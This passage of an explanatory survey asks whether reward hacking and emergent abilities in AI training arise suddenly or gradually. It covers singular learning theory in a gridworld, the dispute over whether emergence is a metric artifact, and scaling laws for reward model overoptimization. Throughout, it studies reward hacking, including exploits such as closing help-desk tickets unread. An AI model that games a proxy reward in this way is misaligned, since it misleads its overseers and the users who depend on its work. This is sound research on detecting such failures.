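Xu's experiments show that trained policies can be sensitive to the reward. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model using separate reward models for safety, human values and general requests, then repeated the training with a slightly modified safety reward model. The two models performed very differently on safety and values benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also made a large difference. These results don't show a discontinuity, because comparing one model with another can't distinguish a jump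 from a steep slope or from ordinary variation between seeds.

### The tradeoff between regret and complexity

Xu's theorems compare finished policies. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studies why an agent might move through several distinct policies during training. It extends singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for statistical models such as neural networks, where many parameter settings can produce the same behavior.

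The theory describes an idealized learner that spreads its belief over all possible parameter settings. It gives more weight to those with low regret, which is the gap between the best achievable average reward and the reward that a policy earns. After n rollouts, the total weight near a particular solution is roughly e^(−F), where

F = nG + λ log n.

G is the regret, F is the free energy (a term from physics), and λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures complexity. Near a solution, some parameter settings have a regret that exceeds the solution's by less than a given small tolerance. As the tolerance shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to the tolerance raised to the power λ. Halving the tolerance halves the volume if λ is 1, but divides it by about 270 million if λ is 28. A policy with a low λ is simple in the sense that its parameters can be set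 with little precision.

The penalty for regret grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only in proportion to log n. A simple but mediocre policy can therefore hold most of the weight early on, but a better, more complex one eventually overtakes it. Suppose the better policy has a regret that is 0.1 lower and a complexity λ that is 100 higher. Its log-odds are then 0.1n − 100 log n, and the two policies have equal weight at n ≈ 9,118. Around that point, the better policy's share of the weight rises from 10 to 90 percent within about 50 rollouts. The rise follows the same S-curve as in the two-policy model, and it is abrupt for any practical purpose because it takes only 50 rollouts out of about 9,000.

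The calculation drops smaller terms. The theory also requires that no rollout earn more than the optimal average from the same starting point, which rules out many environments that involve chance. For policies that are not optimal, including those an agent passes through on the way to the optimum, it also needs a technical condition that doesn't hold automatically. Most importantly, real agents learn by gradient updates, and Elliott and colleagues state that no one has established exactly how these relate to the theory's idealized learner. They therefore use the theory to generate predictions to test, namely that regret should fall in sudden steps during training and that λ should rise at each step.

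### A mouse, some cheese and three policies

The researchers tested the predictions on an 11-by-11 grid in which a mouse looks for cheese. Reaching the cheese on move t earns γ^(t−1), so shorter paths earn more. In a fraction α of rollouts the cheese can be anywhere, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. The mouse and cheese have only 14,520 possible arrangements, so the researchers could calculate regret exactly, without sampling. They trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when high reward follows them.

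With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, agents typically went through three phases. The researchers estimated λ in each phase for 25 seeds.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean estimate of λ (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 (5.7) |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, going through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126.2 (47.0) |
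| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 (85.2) |

Regret stayed roughly constant within each phase and dropped rapidly between phases, while λ climbed. Elliott and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases".

A threshold metric can't have produced the steps, because regret is continuous and the researchers computed it exactly. They did use a cutoff to label the phases, counting a policy as in a phase when its distance from the ideal version was less than 15 percent of the maximum possible. Varying the cutoff between about 8 and 16 percent changed the time between phases 1 and 2 by up to 43 percent and between phases 2 and 3 by up to 25 percent. The cutoff therefore somewhat affects the measured timing of the transitions, but not the drops in regret.

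Estimates of λ can also reveal changes in the network that regret on the same levels does not. When the researchers estimated λ using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where the policies of phases 2 and 3 are both perfect, the estimate often still spiked or changed course at the transition between the two phases.

The transitions were also fairly regular. The researchers trained 14 or 15 seeds at each of 12 combinations of α and γ. Where agents went from phase 1 to phase 2, the number of updates this took was close to

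−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ),

with a worst error of 9.1 percent. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the formula gives about 990 updates. The researchers fitted it to the same runs they used to judge it, so it isn't a forecast made in advance, but it does show that a sudden change of policy can keep to a schedule. The sequence of phases was less fixed. At two of the 12 combinations agents always skipped phase 2, and at a third they sometimes did.

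Regret on the training objective falls at each step in this experiment. The gridworld therefore shows that reinforcement learning can replace one kind of policy with another in rapid stages, but it contains no collapse of true reward. Longer training helped, because if the run that Elliott and colleagues illustrate had ended after 2,000 updates, it would have produced a mouse that headed for the corner. They describe this behavior as misaligned if the designer wanted the mouse to seek cheese.

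Under the same theory, a collapse could occur if regret were defined by the proxy and the exploit were both more rewarding and more complex than honest behavior. The honest policy would then dominate until n reached the critical value. If the exploit is simpler than honest work, as closing help-desk tickets unread surely is, the tradeoff gives no reason to expect an honest period first. Elliott and colleagues connect their results to reward hacking only by argument. They suggest that reward models may learn simple rules such as "longer responses are better" because a more accurate measure of quality is more complex.

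### What changes inside the network

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), a related paper by most of the same researchers, studies the internals of agents trained in this gridworld. It estimates the susceptibility of each part of a network, meaning how that part's complexity would respond if a particular starting arrangement became slightly more common in training.

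In phase 1, most of the complexity is in the last two layers. The policy is "blind", since the mouse moves the same way whatever it sees. In phase 2, the complexity shifts mostly to the convolutional layers, which process the image of the grid. At the start of phase 3, a second cluster appears in the measurements, made up of starting arrangements in which heading for the corner had earned nothing. These internal changes support the view that the transitions are changes in kind.

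However, the network keeps getting simpler during phase 3 even though the policy hardly changes. The spread of susceptibilities shrinks about sevenfold on average over ten runs. The researchers had suspected that networks keep the corner-seeking method from phase 2 as a subroutine. Their data don't settle this, because most of the apparent trace of phase 2 reflected how recently a network had entered phase 3.

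The researchers also found a possible precursor to the later change of policy in phase 1. Among arrangements in which the blind policy earned nothing, one small group already had unusually large susceptibilities. In these, the cheese is next to the corner and the mouse starts along a wall, so moving up and left leaves it one cell short. When the researchers removed these arrangements from training, only 67 of 100 runs reached phase 3, compared with 96 of 105 under normal training. When they removed a mirror-image set instead, 89 of 100 runs reached it. The near misses therefore help cause the later change, even though the phase 1 policy acts the same way in them as in any other arrangement.

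The timing of phase 3 varied widely under normal training. About 35 percent of runs had reached it by update 5,000, and 91 percent by the end of training, at update 16,270. A graph of average regret over all these runs would fall gradually between those points, even though individual runs changed quickly. A smooth curve averaged over seeds is therefore weak evidence that individual runs change gradually.

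## Language-model benchmarks: jumps made by the metric and jumps that remain

Elliott and colleagues could calculate regret exactly in their small gridworld. Researchers usually test language models more crudely, with a list of questions whose answers are each marked right or wrong. The argument that sharp transitions are artifacts of measurement comes from a dispute over such tests. The dispute was about abilities rather than reward hacking, specifically whether a language model can go suddenly from failing a task to doing it well as developers make it larger.

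### Near zero, then well above it

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss, the average error of these predictions, falls smoothly and predictably as models grow. Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which performance didn't follow this trend. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Performance on these tasks stays near random guessing up to some scale, then climbs well above it.

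On an arithmetic test that mixed three-digit sums with two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On a test of word meanings in context, even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested.

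These results surprised people, but the models were far apart in size, so a gradual improvement could have looked sudden. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, and the largest had 13 times as many parameters as the next largest. In the MMLU comparison, the two largest Chinchilla models had 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the two largest Gopher models had 7 and 280 billion.

### Raising a probability to the tenth power

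The best-known reply came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They began with a model of N parameters whose loss per token follows a power law, (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. The loss is minus the logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so p = e^(−loss). Suppose a test counts an answer as right only if all L of its tokens are right. If the tokens are independent, the accuracy is

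p^L = e^(−L(N/c)^α).

For an answer of L = 10 tokens, raising the probability p of getting each token right from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.95 raises accuracy from 0.11 to 0.35 to 0.60. The average number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5. This average is close to the token edit distance, the fewest tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

The table uses invented numbers to show what happens over a wide range of sizes if the loss halves with each tenfold increase in size.

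| Relative model size | Loss per token | p | Wrong tokens out of 10 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 61% |

The smallest models appear unable to do the task, although they improve steadily on individual tokens. Accuracy then rises, but not very steeply. In this formula, it goes from 10 to 90 percent when the loss falls by a factor of 22, whatever the length of the answer. At the table's rate of improvement, that takes an increase in model size of more than four orders of magnitude. Longer answers move the rise to larger models without making it any steeper on a logarithmic scale of size. Exact matching therefore explains the long flat stretch better than it explains a sudden jump, which also requires models widely spaced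 in size or a loss that falls quickly on the task. Schaeffer and colleagues list sparse sampling of large models among the causes, along with the metric and small test sets.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition as 1 percent at about 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. Under the formula, minus the logarithm of accuracy should follow a power law in model size. A power law fitted to the two smaller models, taking the smallest as GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter version, predicts an accuracy of 79 percent for the largest. The close match is partly luck, because a rounded 1 percent could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, which moves the prediction between about 71 and 87 percent. The forecast was also made in hindsight. Still, the two smaller models' results contained much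 more information about the largest than their low accuracies suggest.

The metric doesn't explain everything here, because the fit also requires the loss on this task to fall about elevenfold while the model grows thirteenfold. The assumption that tokens are independent is also wrong, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. When adding numbers, for instance, a missed carry can make more than one digit wrong.

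*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes making forecasts like this one routine. Researchers would fit a curve to smaller models' confidence, use it to predict the size at which the pass-or-fail score will jump, and compare the prediction with what happens. If the continuous measure itself jumped, they would have evidence of a real discontinuity.

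### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly.

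They also gave the models more questions, because a small test can easily miss a low success rate. With enough questions, every model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts. In the original evidence, one of the tasks that Wei and colleagues analyzed, on logical arguments, had only 32 questions, so its score could move only in steps of about three percentage points.

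Schaeffer and colleagues then surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They reasoned that if abilities really emerge, a model family should show the jump on a task under every sensible metric. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics ever showed a possible jump. By Wei's hand-assigned labels, the count was 4 of 39, and more than 92 percent of the labeled cases came from just two metrics. These were exact string match and a multiple-choice metric that gives a point when the correct option has the highest probability, however narrow its lead. On multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities that a model gives to the options.

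BIG-Bench also offers many chances to find a jump by accident. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, or about 88,000 combinations. A few would probably show a sudden rise even if every underlying trend were smooth.

Finally, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and the squared error of the reconstructions fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the share of images with an error below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with transformers that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a network classified every character in a sequence correctly. These experiments prove that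 a metric can create a jump, but they are not evidence that one did so in any particular language model.

The claim became more modest before publication. The preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* calls the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The published version, which won Schaeffer and colleagues an award at the NeurIPS conference, says "possibly responsible for some" and adds that language models may still have emergent abilities. The stronger version reached the public in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), where Schaeffer says of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". That conclusion holds only if every important jump is an artifact and someone is tracking the right continuous measure beforehand.

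### Objections to the metrics on both sides

Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact matching can hide gradual improvement. They checked six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores seemed to jump. On all six, the loss on the correct answers fell even among models that scored no better than chance. But on three tasks where the model writes out its answer, the jump remained under every metric that BIG-Bench provides, including some that give partial credit. They concluded that exact matching was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps.

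However, metrics that give partial credit don't always change gradually. Two of the metrics they relied on, BLEU and ROUGE, measure how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference text. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both scores fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for example from 5 to 10 percent. BLEU can give zero to a perfect three-word answer because it requires a matching run of four words. A jump in BLEU is therefore weak evidence that an ability appeared suddenly.

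Berti and colleagues raise similar doubts about the metrics that show smooth progress. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is wrong by 7,000 but only one token away in edit distance, so a smooth curve in edit distance may not show smooth progress in arithmetic. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues used a logarithmic vertical axis to show that accuracy rises smoothly when measured more precisely. On that axis, a rise from 10 to 100 percent takes up only as much space as a rise from 1 to 10 percent.

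Berti and colleagues object most specifically to the survey's rule for finding jumps in BIG-Bench. According to them, the survey counted a jump only if its emergence score exceeded 100. This score is the range of a model family's results divided by the square root of the median squared difference between neighboring sizes. In their example, four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The range is 85 and the divisor is 10, so the emergence score is only 8.5, despite a leap of 70 points between the last two models. They suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably count as emergent, but their own example scores below 20.

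The emergence score, however, depends mainly on how flat the results are among small models. Six models that score 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 25 percent get an emergence score of 200 for a final jump of less than 20 points. A high cutoff therefore misses some large jumps and catches some small ones. This weakens the count of 5 in 39 metrics, but not the count of 4 in 39, which came from hand labels. The strength of the 92 percent figure as evidence depends on how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics overall.

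### Thresholds in pretraining loss

A more direct reply is to look for abrupt changes under continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained three models from scratch, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on 12 English and Chinese datasets. They then plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. Because each model had dozens of closely spaced checkpoints, this largely removes the problem of gaps between model sizes.

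Models of different sizes fell on the same curve of performance against loss, so a small model that had trained for longer did about as well as a larger one with the same loss. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, each on no more than 500 billion tokens, and all stayed close to chance on the same four.

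Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this did not reflect progress on the exam. A model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while one that always gives each of the four options 25 percent gets 0.75. Neither model's predictions depend on the question, so the score can halve without any gain in knowledge. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge, and the models scored below 0.75 only once their loss had passed the threshold.

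This argument also counts against the LaMDA result. A continuous metric can be smooth because it tracks something other than the ability in question, and that may have happened here. Du and colleagues suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better on the four tasks than it would have by giving every option equal probability, and the smaller ones improved smoothly only in how they guessed. Wei and colleagues had noticed something similar in their own data on three multiple-choice tasks, where the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers changed together as models grew and separated only at a certain scale.

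The performance curve still bends upward after the change of metric, but it no longer jumps. Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" after the threshold, and their proposed formula is zero above a certain loss and rises as the loss falls below it. This weakens the claim that the transition is sharp but supports the claim that it is unpredictable, because extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would have predicted no improvement. The location of the bend can also be hard to predict for other models, because loss values depend on the training text and on how developers split it into tokens.

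Some changes look steep even under continuous metrics. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. Below a critical share of biographies, models memorized almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transition also appeared in the loss on held-out data, which is a continuous metric. Gu and colleagues explain it by treating the model as a learner that allocates its limited capacity where doing so lowers the total loss most. This resembles the switch between two policies, since a small change in the payoff can greatly change the best allocation.

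*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several measures while the loss changed smoothly. Across five seeds, the average length of correctly spelled words in the models' output rose along an S-curve from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and several other statistics changed in the same stretch of training. The researchers take this agreement as evidence against a metric artifact. It is suggestive, but the word statistics also depend on a cutoff, because a string of letters either counts as a correct word or doesn't.

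### Two hundred training runs per size

Both sides mostly compared single models of each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined many models of each size. In its main experiment, small transformers were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 models trained from different random seeds at each width and depth. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had mostly failed.

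As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from low to high accuracy. But the share of runs with more than 20 percent accuracy mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. Someone who trained one network per size could see either a sudden jump or a fairly straight line, depending on whether each run landed in the low-accuracy or high-accuracy cluster. The invented traffic-network example assumed the same pattern.

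Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change. Successful runs first appeared when networks reached three layers or a certain small width, and they immediately formed a separate cluster. The researchers interpret this point as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a single series of networks would probably have put the threshold too high. In a second task, counting, average accuracy fell over a range of widths and then recovered because the share of successful runs did the same, while the successful runs themselves kept improving.

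To test whether exact matching had created the clusters, the team used a continuous error score. They took the largest loss on any single token in each answer, then averaged over answers. The runs still formed two clusters under this score, which changes continuously if every token's loss does. However, scoring an answer by its worst token is quite harsh, and a harsh enough score can exaggerate the gap between two groups.

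Their experiment on MMLU avoids this problem because it uses the ordinary loss. Repeatedly pretraining a large model would have cost too much, so they took a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They used 80 seeds per mixture. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10 percent, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25 percent, the level of guessing. With more than 20 percent, all runs scored around or above that level. At the 10 percent mixture, the distribution of MMLU loss across seeds also had more than one peak (a statistical test rejected a single peak, p < 0.001), while the distribution of pretraining loss had only one.

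These clusters reflect a basic ability, answering with one of the permitted letters. Runs near zero had not learned it, and many of those near 25 percent had learned little else. Partly resetting a small model is also only a rough substitute for training a large one from scratch. But the result does show that two kinds of outcome can stay distinct under a continuous metric.

The closest parallel to reward hacking is a grammar experiment in the same paper. Small language models learned to turn statements into questions by moving a verb to the front. Every training question fit both of two rules, "move the main verb's auxiliary" and "move the first auxiliary". The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the main-verb rule gives correct English. With six layers, most of the 80 networks, each trained from a different random seed, followed that rule every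 time, but some followed the other rule and scored zero. With three layers, scores clustered around 70 percent because few networks applied either rule consistently. More capacity made the networks more consistent but did not determine which rule they followed. The training questions could not distinguish the two rules, just as a proxy reward may not distinguish an honest policy from a hack.

Large surveys of finished models can miss this kind of split. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025) that analyzed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Scores changed continuously with model size on all 12 benchmarks, without a sharp transition, though some curves flattened or turned down. But pooling thousands of models with different training data would smooth out jumps at different sizes, just as averaging over the gridworld runs smoothed out their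 changes of policy.

### When the task is a hurdle

A sharp transition can come from the scoring rule and still matter. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of an athlete training to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases smoothly with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Suppose the height of each attempt varies around its average with a standard deviation of 5 centimeters. At an average of 90 centimeters, the athlete clears the hurdle about 2 percent of the time, and at 110 centimeters, about 98 percent. A coach who records heights can anticipate this rise, but what matters in a race is whether the athlete clears the hurdle.

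Barak argues that many real tasks, especially ones that involve long chains of reasoning, require every step to be correct, because one mistake can ruin everything after it. Exact match, the metric that Schaeffer and colleagues criticize, is then a reasonable way to score these tasks. It would be odd, for example, to score a proof by its edit distance from a valid one.

Barak adds that nobody may know how to break a task into smaller, predictable parts until a model has solved it. In that case, a smooth measure exists in principle, but forecasters can't use it. Barak and colleagues had earlier studied networks learning parity, which is whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. Both the error and the loss fell abruptly, even though the loss is a continuous measure. The network's weights on the relevant bits showed gradual progress, but finding it required knowing which bits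 were relevant.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, as of late 2026, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations during single training runs. It is still unclear which changes in behavior reflect a new internal mechanism.

### From benchmark scores to true reward

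The same arithmetic can make a true reward collapse. Suppose an agent's task has 100 steps and the true reward is 1 if no step fails and 0 otherwise. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, the average true reward is 0.99^100, or 0.37. If that probability falls to 0.95, the average true reward falls to 0.006. The average number of failed steps per run has risen from one to five, while the average true reward has fallen by 98 percent.

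However, this metric doesn't produce the well-known pattern from the 2022 simulations, in which the true reward holds steady and then collapses. Raising a probability to a high power hides small gains near zero, which is why benchmarks look flat before they rise, but it magnifies small losses near one. If reliability per step slips from 1 to 0.999, the share of perfect runs falls to 90 percent. An all-or-nothing true reward would therefore show declining reliability early, provided the agent started out almost perfect.

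A pass mark that tolerates some failures produces the plateau. The table compares three true rewards for the same agent, again assuming that steps fail independently.

| Reliability per step | Share of steps done properly | Runs with no failures | Runs with at most 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 37% | Almost 100% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.003% | 58% |
| 0.85 | 85% | Almost 0% | 10% |

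In the last column, the true reward seems fine until reliability drops below 0.95, and then it collapses. A drop like this may come from how the score combines individual steps, so that is worth checking. The drop is not an artifact if 11 failures make a run worthless, as with the help desk's customers.

The metric argument applies only partly to reward hacking. In the p^L model, accuracy always rises when p rises, so plotting one instead of the other changes a curve's steepness but never its direction. Rescoring can therefore make a fall in true reward look more gradual, but it can't explain why true reward fell while the proxy reward rose.

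In reinforcement learning, the score also affects the model's behavior, because the agent learns from the proxy reward. Schaeffer and colleagues instead hold a model's outputs fixed and compare ways of scoring them, so the metric has no influence on the model. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and is rewarded only if all ten succeed. An agent that gets each step right half the time earns the reward about once in 1,000 attempts, which gives training very little to reinforce. At 80 percent per step, it succeeds about once in nine attempts, and training can quickly make the exploit more common. The all-or-nothing reward has then changed what the agent does, and rescoring its rollouts can't undo that change.

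Reinforcement learning also differs from pretraining in that the agent learns from its own rollouts, while pretraining text stays the same whatever the model has learned. A hack that becomes more common therefore gets reinforced more often. In the two-policy model, this feedback makes the hack rate rise faster and faster until it reaches one half. Schaeffer and colleagues start from a loss that falls smoothly with model size, which many experiments support for pretraining. Their argument gives no comparable reason to expect a hack rate to change smoothly during training.

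Finally, some true rewards, including those in the 2022 simulations, are already continuous and have no pass mark to remove.

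## Learned reward models: a smooth rise and fall of true reward

The main counterexample to sudden collapse comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method developers use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, to predict which answer people will prefer. The chatbot then learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and too much training against it makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and found that the true reward rose and fell along a smooth curve.

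### A gold model in place of people

Collecting enough human judgments to trace such a curve is usually too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its score as the true reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels.

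They optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The other was reinforcement learning, which, unlike best-of-n sampling, changes the model itself.

To put both methods on one scale, they measured how far each had moved from the starting policy π₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy π from π₀ is the average, over answers that π gives, of

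log(π(answer)/π₀(answer)).

The KL divergence of π from π₀ is zero if the two policies are identical. If π always gives an answer that π₀ gives once in 1,000 attempts, it is log 1,000, or 6.9 (all logarithms here are natural). For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, d.

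They set the starting policy's true reward to zero and found that the true reward R was close to

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α sets how much true reward the policy gains at first, and β sets how quickly the gains diminish. Both varied smoothly with the size of the proxy, except that in reinforcement learning a single α worked for every size. Larger proxies there had a lower β.

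Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is a little weaker. That formula also extrapolated well from short distances to longer ones, but the researchers had seen all the data when they chose it. It also can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

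### A curve that can stretch but not sharpen

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at a true reward of 1.36 when d = 2.7 (a KL divergence of 7.4) and returns to zero when d = 7.4 (a KL divergence of 55). Beyond that point, the policy is worse than it was before training, even if its proxy reward is still rising.

Changing α and β rescales the curves but doesn't change their shape. If x is the distance divided by the distance at which true reward peaks, every reinforcement-learning curve is the peak true reward times x(1 − log x), and every best-of-n curve is the peak true reward times x(2 − x). The true reward therefore returns to zero at 2.7 times the peak distance in reinforcement learning and at twice the peak distance in best-of-n. No choice of constants can produce a long plateau followed by a sudden drop, so the good fits are evidence that the true reward declined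 gradually.

A smooth curve can still be hard to forecast. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small error in β causes a large error in the predicted peak. A developer who estimated β as 0.45 instead of 0.5 would expect the peak at a KL divergence of 11.5 rather than 7.4. Estimating β also requires measurements of the true reward, which developers outside such experiments have to pay people to provide.

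### How the horizontal axis changes the picture

Developers usually track a training run by step rather than by its distance d from the starting policy. Suppose two runs follow the curve in the example and both reach d = 7.4 at step 1,000, but d grows at a steady rate in one and doubles every 100 steps in the other.

| Training step | True reward, d grows steadily | True reward, d doubles every 100 steps |
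|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 1.35 | 0.24 |
| 600 | 1.13 | 0.64 |
| 800 | 0.66 | 1.28 |
| 900 | 0.35 | 1.28 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the steady run, the true reward takes 632 steps to fall from its peak to zero. In the accelerating run, it rises for more than 850 steps and then falls to zero in 144, which most people would call a collapse. Yet the two runs have the same true reward at any distance from the starting policy, and neither uses a threshold metric. The choice of axis can also make a decline look slower. If KL divergence, rather than its square root, grew at a steady rate, the same fall would take 865 of the 1,000 steps.

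The natural axis for best-of-n is the number of samples, which greatly stretches the decline. If true reward peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4, the peak comes at about 150 samples and the return to zero at about 24 million.

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew fairly steadily and true reward declined gradually against both d and training steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, describes a more abrupt-looking run, without a learned reward model, in which the reward and the real accuracy diverged at step 1302. But accuracy had begun to decline before this visible collapse. By step 1000, the model's accuracy on held-out questions had dropped from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.

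Plotting true reward against KL divergence can also hide a real jump. Suppose the starting policy in the two-policy model uses the exploit once in 1,000 attempts, and training changes only how often it does so. The average true reward equals the share of honest attempts, so it is 0.9 at d = 0.6, 0.5 at d = 1.7 and 0.1 at d = 2.4, which is nearly a straight line. If a single update took the policy from 10 to 90 percent exploits, a graph against training steps would show a sudden drop. A graph against d would still show a gentle slope, because the same update would make d jump from 0.6 to 2.4. A smooth curve against d is therefore weak evidence of gradual change unless d itself grew smoothly during training, as it did for Gao and colleagues.

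KL divergence is also not a universal measure of how hard a method has optimized. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain in reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

### Later tests and theory

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three of these methods and seven strengths of KL-divergence constraint. They measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. Again, true reward generally rose and then fell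 as the models moved away from their starting point.

The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The data support a smooth rise and fall but don't determine its exact formula. Runs with loose constraints often did best after a quarter of the training data, but Rafailov and colleagues had only four intermediate checkpoints per run, too few to show how abruptly the decline began.

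*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* gives a theoretical reason to expect a single hump in true reward. Its theorem covers methods with a setting, such as n in best-of-n, that steadily shifts probability from answers with a low proxy reward to answers with a higher one. According to the theorem, the average of any bounded true reward has at most one turning point as the setting increases. The average can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

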